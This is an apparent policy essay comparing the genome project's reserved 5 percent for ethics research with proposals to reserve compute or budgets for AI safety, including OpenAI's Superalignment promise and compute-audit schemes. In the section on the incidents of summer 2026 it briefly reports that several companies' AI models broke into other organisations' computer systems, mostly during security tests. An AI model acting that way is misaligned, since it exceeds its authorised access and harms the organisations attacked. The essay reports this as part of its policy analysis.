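| Education and resources | 42 | 46 |

ERPEG found the best work in medicine, where NHGRI had concentrated. In 1994, expecting scientists to find more genes that raise the risk of cancer, NHGRI asked for studies of how to test and counsel people. It formed the 15 winning teams into a consortium, which met every year and later added five more. In 1997 the members jointly published advice on consent for cancer gene tests and on follow-up care for people with an inherited risk. The ELSI Research Advisors counted more than 750 citations of these papers by 2005. ERPEG thought that without the consortium, the guidance would almost certainly not have existed or would have been less carefully thought through.

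This is probably the program's clearest success. The researchers started before most of the tests were in use, they studied a question doctors needed answered, and doctors could follow the advice without waiting for a new law.

The same process could take a long time, as it did for cystic fibrosis, Hanna's example of research that came too late. A consensus conference did not consider the results of the carrier testing studies until April 1997, and professional bodies expected to have guidelines ready in the spring of 2000. The research still reached the doctors who were to offer the test, nine years after NIH had asked for the studies.

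The emphasis on medicine left gaps elsewhere. Almost all of the clinical studies gathered data, through surveys, trials or other methods, and ERPEG found very few purely legal, historical or philosophical analyses. Few grantees were economists, anthropologists or moral philosophers, and few belonged to ethnic minorities. Few projects addressed broad questions, such as whether it is fair to protect people with genetic risks better than people whose poor health comes from being born into poverty. Grantees had also largely neglected the effect of commercial interests on genome research, although Celera had by then existed for almost two years.

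ERPEG blamed some of this on NIH's long application form. As a remedy, it proposed small grants of under $50,000 a year each, with $200,000 to $300,000 reserved for a trial. NHGRI adopted small grants soon afterwards, but they made up less than 5 percent of the ethics budget in each year up to 2004.

Education was the hardest area to judge. DOE had helped train more than 1,200 judges in genetics, and one of its grantees sent free teaching materials to more than 30,000 biology teachers. But no education project had properly tested afterward whether its audience had learned anything. ERPEG was especially unsure about the effect of television and radio programs.

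ELSI applications consistently scored lower in peer review, so a critic could conclude that the reserved money paid for weaker work than NIH would otherwise have funded. ERPEG mostly blamed the reviewing, and asked for a permanent panel whose members could learn to judge such work consistently. Poor reviewing and weaker proposals could both have contributed, especially in such a new field. ERPEG conceded that some of the earliest grants had produced little, but found that applications had improved dramatically since.

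Neither agency had a proper system for recording what its grantees produced. Grantees had to send a final report within a year of a project's end, but many published their findings later, and federal rules limited how often officials could ask them about their work. ERPEG therefore relied partly on a citation search, while warning that citations are a poor measure of an article's quality or its effect on policy. In 2005 the ELSI Research Advisors were still asking NHGRI to start discussing what would count as success.

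Twenty years later NHGRI's staff had completed a larger analysis, covering more than 600 awards over the program's 35 years. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) describes advisers discussing it in September 2025 and suggesting journals that might publish it. The analysis should give a better account of what the money bought, though the topics grantees studied don't show whether anybody used the results.

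### Criticisms and replies

The oldest complaint is that ELSI researchers cannot be independent of genome science while its budget pays them. Some commentators go further and argue that the arrangement turns them into mediators who help the public accept new technology.

Juengst had replied in the 1990s that researchers proposed the projects themselves, and most of the money still went to projects of this kind. In fiscal year 2023, such grants took 71 percent of the ethics budget, including training, according to NHGRI. Juengst's reply is a good answer to the charge that NHGRI buys favourable findings, but it is less persuasive about the choice of subjects, because applicants can read the funding calls and will propose what they expect the institute to like.

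Dolan and colleagues defend the program but take this possibility seriously. NHGRI wants to bring genomics into ordinary medicine, which requires thousands of research volunteers and patients willing to use the results. Dolan and colleagues suspect that a new review might find many projects designed to recruit these people and a lack of work critical of genome science, but they had not carried out such a review.

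A second criticism is that the research had no clear route to policymakers. In 2003 a white paper by the ELSI Research Advisors proposed that grantees build up knowledge and NHGRI's policy office explain it to policymakers. Two years later the advisors reported that the official committees that had tried to do this were not familiar enough with the research as a whole.

NHGRI responded by creating larger research centres, partly to translate research into policy. In September 2004 it funded four full centres and three exploratory ones, including the one at Duke. The centres took 19 percent of the ethics budget in their first year, and the advisers projected that they might take more than half by 2009. Meanwhile, new awards of all kinds fell from 52 percent of the budget in 2000 to 27 percent in 2004, and existing commitments took more than 85 percent of the 2005 budget. By 2023 the centres,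 a website for the field and a conference together took 22 percent, so the projection did not describe a lasting trend.

Some researchers who had worked in these centres concluded that it would be a mistake to make every ELSI program show a direct effect on policy. Dolan and colleagues agree, and propose that NHGRI either stop asking academics for policy recommendations or give the work to people with the right training. They also think agencies outside NIH should make national science policy. This seems sensible, but it means a share of the research budget is not enough on its own, and somebody else has to pay for a separate policy body and listen to it.

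The third criticism is that ELSI researchers exaggerate the dangers. Because they study technologies before most people use them, they have to imagine what might go wrong. Critics call the result "speculative ethics" and fear that it misleads the public and leads to bad policy.

Genetic discrimination is a fair test of this charge. After a decade of grants, ERPEG still found no good measurement of how often discrimination happened, and noted relatively few documented cases. Congress passed GINA without waiting for much more certainty. This partly supports the critics. But a rare harm can still justify a law if fear of it keeps people from taking useful tests or joining research, and research that starts only once the harm is common will come too late to prevent it. ELSI's weakness here was that it publicised the danger before measuring it, when grantees could have done both.

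More recently, the bioethicists Fabi and Goldberg have argued that funders' preference for genetics and other new technologies takes attention away from problems that do more harm to people of colour. NHGRI can do little about this by itself, because the law ties its ethics money to the genome. Any such set-aside pays for ethics work where the technical budget is large, which may not be where the ethical problems are worst.

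Defenders also claim, more broadly, that the program created a field. Before 1990, policymakers had very little literature to consult on the social effects of new technologies. ERPEG thought the program's greatest effect might be that scientists came to see ethical and social questions as legitimate, and increasingly had to explain why a project did not need ethical study. That is plausible but very hard to measure, and ERPEG's members belonged to the field they were praising.

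### The share after the genome project

NHGRI's 5 percent obligation continued after the sequencing ended in 2003, because Congress had tied it to the institute's purpose rather than to a finishing date. But the ethics budget soon stopped growing and barely changed for more than a decade.

| Fiscal year | ELSI budget ($ million) | NHGRI money for outside researchers ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
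| 2004 | 18.5 | – | – |
| 2016 | 18.9 | – | – |
| 2018 | 21 | 391 | 5.4 |
| 2019 | 21 | 405 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 22 | 430 | 5.1 |
| 2021 | 23 | 437 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 23.5 | – | At least 5, according to NHGRI |

The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from Dolan and colleagues, who give the ethics budget in whole millions, so the true percentages could be slightly higher or lower. Changes of a few tenths of a point between years therefore mean little, but the share was at or above 5 percent in all four years.

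The ethics budget remained a steady percentage of the institute's budget, but its purchasing power fell by roughly a fifth between 2003 and 2023. It grew by 31 percent, while American consumer prices rose by about 65 percent. Over the same period, genetic testing spread from specialist clinics to ordinary medicine and to companies that sell tests directly to customers. Because the set-aside was tied to the institute's budget, it did not grow in step with the number of people whom genetics affected.

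NHGRI's *Director’s Report* (2024) puts the institute's total 2024 appropriation at $663.2 million. The 2023 ethics budget would be about 3.5 percent of that, compared with 3.9 percent at the end of the genome project.

DOE's program did not last. In 2004 the department was still helping to pay for the research centres at Stanford and Duke, but it could not commit money to them beyond 2005. The ELSI Research Advisors projected that outside contributions to the centres would drop from $625,000 in 2005 to $50,000 in 2006, mostly for this reason. Dolan and colleagues write that DOE "ultimately retired" its ethics program, without giving a date.

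DOE kept its promise through the race without any law requiring it to, so its later withdrawal is a useful comparison with NHGRI. DOE had promised 3 percent of its Human Genome Project money, and that project ended in 2003. To continue, the department would have had to make a new promise about a different budget, and NHGRI's example was no longer enough to make it do so. NHGRI's share survived the end of the project because its director was still legally required to set it aside. The agencies also differed in other ways, since genomics was still NHGRI's whole purpose but only a small part of DOE's. Even so, the law very probably mattered more after the race than during it.

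Other ethics programs at NIH support this view. In 1999 NIH started three agency-wide schemes for research, training and careers in the ethics of studies on human subjects, partly in response to President Clinton's 1997 apology for the Tuskegee experiments, in which federal researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated. By 2005 the training and career schemes had expired, and NIH had extended the research scheme for only one year. Ten NIH institutes signed on to NHGRI's calls for ethics research in 2004, which shows interest, but nothing bound a new director to continue any of this work.

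### Staff, rules and budgets in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a 2026 budget that would have cut NIH to $27.9 billion and combined many of its institutes. Genome research would have joined biomedical imaging and other fields in an enlarged National Institute of General Medical Sciences, Healthcare Dive reported. This threatened the set-aside more than a smaller percentage would have, because the law on ethics money refers to the director and purpose of the genome institute. If that institute had disappeared, Congress would have needed to decide whether the 5 percent should apply to the enlarged institute, to part of it or to nothing.

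Congress largely rejected the plan. It gave NIH $47.5 billion for 2026 and kept NHGRI as a separate institute. NHGRI received $663.2 million, according to Hutter, the same amount as in 2024. If the part for outside researchers also stayed about the same, the ethics minimum in 2026 would be close to the $23.5 million of 2023. This is an estimate, because neither Hutter's presentation nor the ethics advisers' report of the same day gives a total for ethics spending.

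The administration's 2027 request, released on 3 April 2026, was milder for genomics. It proposed cutting NHGRI's budget by 6.5 percent, to $620 million, and abolishing three other NIH institutes and centres. If the cut fell evenly, ethics would lose about $1.5 million. FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, notes that the request only states the administration's priorities and that Congress sets the final amounts.

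Staff and communication suffered before funding did. By May 2026 NHGRI had lost its communications staff, could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep one. Its ethics advisers, the Genomics and Society Working Group, normally meet every three months but had met only twice since their previous annual report. They suggested other ways to reach researchers, such as professional societies' mailing lists, informal office hours and journal articles. In January they had said it was "imperative" for the institute to tell people that it valued ELSI research and still had money for it, which suggests that researchers had begun to doubt this.

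NIH also cancelled many grants across the agency in 2025. The working group's report does not cover cancellations, and the 5 percent rule would not have prevented them. The rule protects a yearly total, so NHGRI could end one ethics project, fund another and still comply.

A change in how NIH pays for grants may have a similar effect. An institute usually pays for a multi-year project one year at a time. NHGRI's acting director explained in NIH's *Inside Extramural* that in 2025 and 2026 the institute increasingly committed the full cost at the start, partly because it had fewer people to manage grants. Suppose an ethics project costs $500,000 a year for four years. Paying in advance uses $2 million of this year's ethics money, which would otherwise cover the first year of four projects. The institute meets its 5 percent either way, but far fewer new researchers get a grant in the year of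 the change. The institute should have more money free in later years if its budget holds.

NIH also changed peer review. Under a temporary system introduced after a government shutdown and extended to September 2026, panels discuss only about the top third of applications. The next third can still receive money without a discussion, but the rest generally cannot. This could particularly disadvantage ethics proposals, since a lawyer on the panel may need to explain to a geneticist why a legal argument is original. There is no evidence yet on whether it has.

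New rules on subject matter may have more influence on what ELSI researchers study. NIH now requires scientists who focus on people of a particular ancestry to justify that choice scientifically and show that it bears directly on the health outcomes under study. A geneticist may find this easy, but the link to a health outcome is less direct for a scholar who studies how a community understands genetics or why its members distrust research. The ethics advisers singled out health disparities research as an area where institutions were interpreting the new priorities differently because NIH had not given clear guidance.

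Even so, in May 2026 NHGRI presented a plan to renew its main ethics call, dating from March 2025, with only minor changes, although it was closing several calls on other subjects and sending applicants to NIH's general ones. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) still invites legal, economic and philosophical analysis and encourages researchers to involve communities where appropriate. Exploratory projects could run for one to three years and larger ones for up to five. The legal minimum is a likely reason this call survived when others did not, since NHGRI needs enough good ethics proposals to spend the money on.

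### Dutch and Norwegian copies

Several countries set up programs like ELSI, usually replacing "implications" with "aspects" and calling the field ELSA. The Netherlands and Norway also copied the idea of a reserved share.

In 2001 the Dutch government allocated €189 million to genomics and earmarked 4 percent, or about €7.6 million, for research on its ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal aspects. An independent task force, the Netherlands Genomics Initiative, ran the investment. According to Dolan and colleagues, in 2004 it devoted 5 percent of its budget to projects that researchers proposed themselves, as in the United States, and to a Centre for Society and Genomics, which housed about 50 research projects. The centre gave the field a seemingly permanent home, which the American program lacked until it created its own centres.

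The centre later changed its name to cover the life sciences in general. From about 2005, ELSA research in the Netherlands and several other countries also spread to nanotechnology, information technology and neuroscience. But the Dutch 5 percent was a share of the task force's budget, so it did not obviously apply to any other money once that investment ended.

Norway's research council first funded ELSA work through a separate program, which covered functional genomics, the study of what genes do, from 2002 to 2007, and then nanotechnology and new materials until 2014. After that, it moved the work into its technology programs, BIOTEK2021 and NANO2021, which allocated between 2 and 5 percent of their funding to it. Dolan and colleagues still described both programs as ongoing in 2022. Social scientists now worked closer to the engineers, as the American advisers had wanted for years, but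 lost a program of their own. A range gives managers much more freedom than a minimum. A Norwegian program could cut its ethics share from 5 percent to 2 and stay within the range, while the director of NHGRI could go below the minimum only by certifying to Congress that there were too few good proposals.

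## 2023 to 2026: promises and proposals to reserve a share for AI safety

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far on controlling future AI systems. No law required this promise or James Watson's 1988 promise of money for ethics. Within a year OpenAI had closed the team it set up for the work, and people who knew the team said it had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

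AI developers use the word "compute" for computing power, which means time on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies need it to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Compute makes up most of what AI companies spend, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), so a developer that promises compute is promising what it spends the most on.

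### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made its promise on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and admitted it had no way of controlling such a system. It gave a new Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and cofounder Ilya Sutskever, four years to solve the problem. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a vast amount of compute. This plan could not work without a great many chips, whereas ethics grantees in the genome project had needed little besides salaries.

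OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. But the South China Morning Post soon reported the promise without the words "to date", and the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute". Under the newsletter's wording, the allocation would have grown with the company, as the ethics money grew with NHGRI's budget.

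The amount was unclear even with the correct base. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. If it meant to give the researchers a fifth of those chips, they would have 20 for four years. If it meant a fifth of the work those chips could do in one year, spread over four years, they would have the equivalent of 5. If the company had 1,000 chips by 2026, 20 chips would be 2 percent of its compute and 5 would be half a percent.

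The team did not know which reading was right. For the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra GPUs between these reviews, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused.

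The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike supported their account publicly when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop, a technology news site, summarised another report in which a team member said that OpenAI had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. The two reports may share some sources. A later and much lower figure, 1 to 2 percent, comes from a *New Yorker* investigation, as summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary does not make clear what the percentage is a share of, so it may not be directly comparable with the 20 percent.

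Internal politics probably made the compute shortage worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage then grew worse because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its allocation. One disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, the team had to argue for compute that the company had already publicly promised, and a set-aside is supposed to make that unnecessary.

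OpenAI dissolved the team that May, ten months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the work into its broader research. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. This is a legitimate argument about which safety work to do, but it does not explain what happened to the compute.

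OpenAI could argue that it has not broken its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", not specifically to the Superalignment team. But it had also called that team its "chief basic research bet", and it has apparently published no figures showing that other teams got the compute instead. The Department of Energy kept its voluntary promise for more than a decade, but it had promised only 3 percent, and its budget was public. OpenAI promised a much larger share, and only its staff could see whether it was providing the compute.

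Safety researchers continued to leave OpenAI. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person, had left by August 2024. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a weaker source, reports that the company also closed a six-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

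OpenAI has since granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI wrote that the grant helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. If $7.5 million makes that much difference, independent alignment research must be a small field. The grant is much easier to check than the 2023 promise because it is a stated sum paid to a named recipient.

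### A third of research budgets

Three months after OpenAI's promise, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called for a larger share. It urged big technology firms and public funding bodies to spend "at least one-third" of their AI research and development money on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, co-wrote the paper with other researchers. Unlike the amount OpenAI promised, the amount set aside under this proposal would grow as research spending grew.

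The money was for two groups of problems. The first was technical, about how to build safe general-purpose systems. The second was about giving governments and companies the means to manage risk, such as tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities and would tend to use them, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Most of this is safety work, though "ethical use" could also include implications research.

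Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues worried that without better safety methods, a developer would have to either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind rivals willing to take the risk. They did not claim that a third of the budget would be enough to prevent this. They did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time, and thought that if it could not, extreme government measures would be needed to stop companies from cutting corners.

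They also described a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. The two amounts are comparable only if about another third goes to something else. If everything outside safety went to capabilities, capabilities would get twice as much as safety.

No leading developer appears to have adopted the target, and there is little sign that any company publicly rejected it, perhaps because companies can ignore such an appeal without consequence. Three years later, the head of Anthropic, another large developer, proposed rules for the industry that did not include reserving a share of spending for safety.

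### The genome project as a model for AI

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2024, Lilian Coral called the Human Genome Project a "playbook" for governing AI. She wanted Congress to fund an international effort by universities, national laboratories and companies, with an open language model that civic institutions could use. She drew on the project's Bermuda agreement on releasing data and on its 5 percent for ethics, which she counted among the reasons the project had been a responsible public investment.

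Coral conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because AI has no natural finishing point and companies had already released much of the technology. But she overlooked a more serious difference, competition, which is the main reason to doubt that AI companies will protect money for safety. She described Celera's program as "complementary" and left out the race. She also wrote that the ethics program had "addressed and mitigated" the ethical and legal concerns. The program paid for good research on them, but most of the laws came later and for several reasons.

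Her proposal would not require OpenAI or other private developers to reserve anything. She thought the debate about AI already focused too much on risk, and she wanted public money for ethics inside a public project, which is at least close to what happened in 1990.

In *An ELSI for AI*, published in *Science*, the sociologist Nelson (2025) began with harm that AI products had already done. Her examples included a lawsuit in which parents claimed that ChatGPT had contributed to their 16-year-old son's suicide, and therapy chatbots that generated false claims that they were licensed. According to Nerlich (2025), in *Participation at the core*, Nelson proposed adapting the genome program's approach to AI and putting community engagement at its centre. Nerlich took up the idea but was concerned that language and knowledge barriers make it hard for the public to take part in discussions of AI.

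Nelson's examples suit this model better than the control of superintelligence does. A study of how teenagers use chatbots is implications research, and scholars outside the company could do much of it with grants. But the people in her examples needed somebody to change the products, and the genome grants never gave researchers similar power over the sequencing centres. Dolan and colleagues ask whether a set-aside from a research institute's budget can produce science policy in the public interest at all, which is a reason to be careful about copying the arrangement.

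### What developers spend on safety

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, the company disclosed on 17 September 2026 that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The figure was 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12 percent, depending on the type of research.

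EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July but, unlike the other two accounts, describes the 12 percent as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of all kinds. The other two agree with each other and appeared within about a day of the disclosure, so their reading is more likely to be correct.

What the percentage is taken from matters as much here as it did at NHGRI. Six percent of research compute is less than 6 percent of all compute, because a developer also needs chips to answer customers' requests. If research took two thirds of all compute, safety research would get 4 percent of the total.

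The reported share also depends on how compute is counted. Anthropic counted compute that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work, and called its figures conservative for that reason. Suppose another 10 percent of research compute served both purposes. Counting half of it as safety would raise the total from 6 percent to 11 percent without any extra experiments. Anthropic had no quota to meet, so it had little to gain from the more generous method, but a company required to reach 10 percent could use it to meet the requirement.

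Even so, 6 percent looks low beside what Anthropic's chief executive had written five days earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. The two statements are compatible, because those efforts include policy work and people's time, which need few chips. But anyone who read "a substantial fraction" would probably have guessed more than 6 percent.

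One week chosen and measured by the company is weak evidence, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators verify such numbers. Publishing the results may be hard, as the experience of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, shows. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable in a race, and it would apply equally to a detailed account of how a company uses its compute.

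Information about Chinese developers is even scarcer. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 (3.6 percent) of the 857 models nine companies had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable percentage for American developers.

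The available measures therefore describe different things:

| Developer | Figure | What it is a share of | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Far below the promised 20 percent | Compute secured by July 2023 | Anonymous sources, in Kahn |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | About 6 percent; 12 percent for research done by AI | Compute used for AI research | The company's own estimate |
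| OpenAI, outside alignment research | $7.5 million | Nothing; a fixed sum | The company's announcement |
| Nine Chinese developers, 2021–26 | 3.6 percent | Model releases with a published safety result | SemiAnalysis's count |

### After the incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, in most cases during security tests. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The companies responded mainly by committing time and staff. OpenAI paused some training and halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September.

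Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay that the risks of AI called for "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement", so that prevention could keep up. A larger safety budget does little good if AI systems improve faster than safety research does.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed starting to train its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*). Less than two weeks before, Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, so it had new investors to consider as well as competitors. Amodei also said that six weeks is a lot in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next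 AI model to January*).

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Moving experienced engineers to safety also slows capability work, whereas a company can meet a spending quota by hiring new safety staff and leaving everyone else where they are.

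Part of the effort went into ordinary computer security. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Some of this work protects the public, since a thief who copied a dangerous model could remove its safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. An accountant applying a safety quota would have to decide how much of the work to count as safety.

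None of these steps is permanent. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei called them experiments, so Anthropic could move its engineers back as freely as NIH could have lowered its ethics share before 1993. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind them. Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its good practices, which works best if it is among the leaders. Mowshowitz thinks staying among the leaders also pushes the others to go faster, and that even the industry's best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

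### The White House accord and the laws

In late September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies went to Washington to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary and 308 words long. It calls for safety protocols and for internal teams to monitor a company's own progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). It doesn't specify what share of money, compute or staff a company should devote to safety, so a company could comply with a team of any size.

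David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". In the same week, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. A reserved budget would not have protected them, just as the 5 percent reserved for ethics did not protect the ELSI Working Group.

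The main AI laws do not require developers to spend a fixed share on safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks they find. These laws regulate what developers do and leave developers to work out the cost. China's binding rules mostly cover applications of AI and their effects on users, according to SemiAnalysis, and the country's safety framework sets no binding requirements tied to how capable a model is.

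Amodei's proposals for a federal law follow the same approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the general pace of development. Regulators could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk was unacceptable.

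One of his ideas does resemble a set-aside, though it reserves time instead of money. A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation. During that period the company could still use the model for safety research, but its capabilities researchers would have to keep working with the old one. A regulator might find this easier to check than a percentage, because it would mainly need to know what the new model had been used for.

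### Minimums and maximums for compute

In November 2026 two more proposals appeared that did use percentages. The first was a short post on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers write. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) called for companies to commit now to spending 25 percent of their compute on safety once one of their models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates how capable models are. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 169. The share would rise as models improved beyond 205.

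The trigger would raise the share as the likely danger rose, whereas NHGRI's share stayed at 5 percent however dangerous genetics was that year. A company might also agree more readily to a cost that it does not have to pay yet, though it could just as easily change its mind when the time came. The figure of 25 percent has a weaker basis. The post, which attracted little attention, takes it from nuclear power plants, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of construction costs, and says that 25 percent is too low for systems that powerful.

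In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a limit on the compute that goes to capabilities, instead of a minimum for safety. In their example, a company with no limit spends 66 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. Under the limit, capability research falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. The company can earn money from most of the compute it frees, and does not have to find useful safety work for all of it. This would make the rule less burdensome than a large minimum for safety, and companies would probably be less tempted to evade it.

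Someone would still have to check the numbers, and most of the proposal is about how to do this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. For research jobs it also records the code and data.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, using both AI and people to classify them.
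3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which dealt only with work that served both purposes equally, and it leaves less room to relabel capability work as safety work. They admit that they cannot define the line crisply and that many cases are borderline. They also want false reports to have legal consequences. A company could first publish the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to its financial disclosures, where misleading investors is a serious matter. Anthropic's sale of shares, two days after Dean and Larsen published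 their proposal, made this more practical than it would have been a year earlier.

They do not think the basic version of their method could withstand a company determined to cheat, for example by labelling capability research as something else or running it on chips outside the audit. They believe further safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could easily tell whether a company had cut capability research from 66 percent to 20 percent. But in their example without a limit, research with little effect on capabilities takes up only 4 percent of compute, so a 6 percent error could hide all of it.

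## Whether a fixed share would work for AI developers

NIH kept its 5 percent for ethics throughout the race with Celera. This is a useful precedent for reserving a share of AI developers' budgets for safety only if the two races are alike in the ways that mattered, and if money that stays reserved during a race also makes AI systems safer. The comparison between the races is easier to examine, because simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a share costs.

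### What a share costs in a race

Suppose two equal companies are racing to build the same AI system, and each has 100 units of compute. Economists who study contests often write the first company's chance of winning as

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where x is what the first company spends on speed and y is what its rival spends. The exponent r sets how much spending matters. If r is 1, a company that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely to win. If r is 5, it is 32 times as likely.

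If one company reserves 5 percent for safety and the other reserves nothing, x is 95 and y is 100. The table shows the cautious company's chance of winning at this share and at larger ones.

| Share reserved | Alone, r = 1 | Alone, r = 5 | Both companies reserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 48.7% | 43.6% | 50% |
| 10 percent | 47.4% | 37.1% | 50% |
| 20 percent | 44.4% | 24.7% | 50% |
| One third | 40.0% | 11.6% | 50% |

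These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's chances. The calculation assumes that the companies start equal, that all the reserved compute would otherwise have gone to speed, that safety work never helps a company go faster, and that the rival does not react. Even so, it shows why the size of the share matters so much. A company could reserve 5 percent on its own with little effect on its chances, unless the race is very sensitive to spending. In a race that is that sensitive, a company that reserved a third on its own would probably lose.

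When both companies reserve the same percentage, their odds stay the same even if one is much bigger, because the reduction cancels out of the formula. Reserving the same fixed sum would favor the larger company. If one company has 100 units, the other has 50 and r is 1, the larger company wins 66.7 percent of the time. Its chance stays the same if each reserves 10 percent, but rises to 69.2 percent if each reserves 10 units. Smaller developers therefore have a good reason to prefer a percentage.

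A rule is much harder for companies to tolerate if it doesn't cover one of their competitors. Suppose a law makes two of three equal companies reserve a third of their compute, while the other operates in a country where the law does not apply. The exempt company's chance of winning rises from 33 percent to 43 percent at r = 1, and to 79 percent at r = 5. Under a 5 percent rule, it would rise to only 34 percent at r = 1 and 39 percent at r = 5.

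What a company gives up also depends on where it gets the reserved compute. If it took all of it from the chips that serve customers, it would lose revenue, but its AI development would not slow down, at least until it needed that revenue to buy more chips.

### Races that can end in disaster

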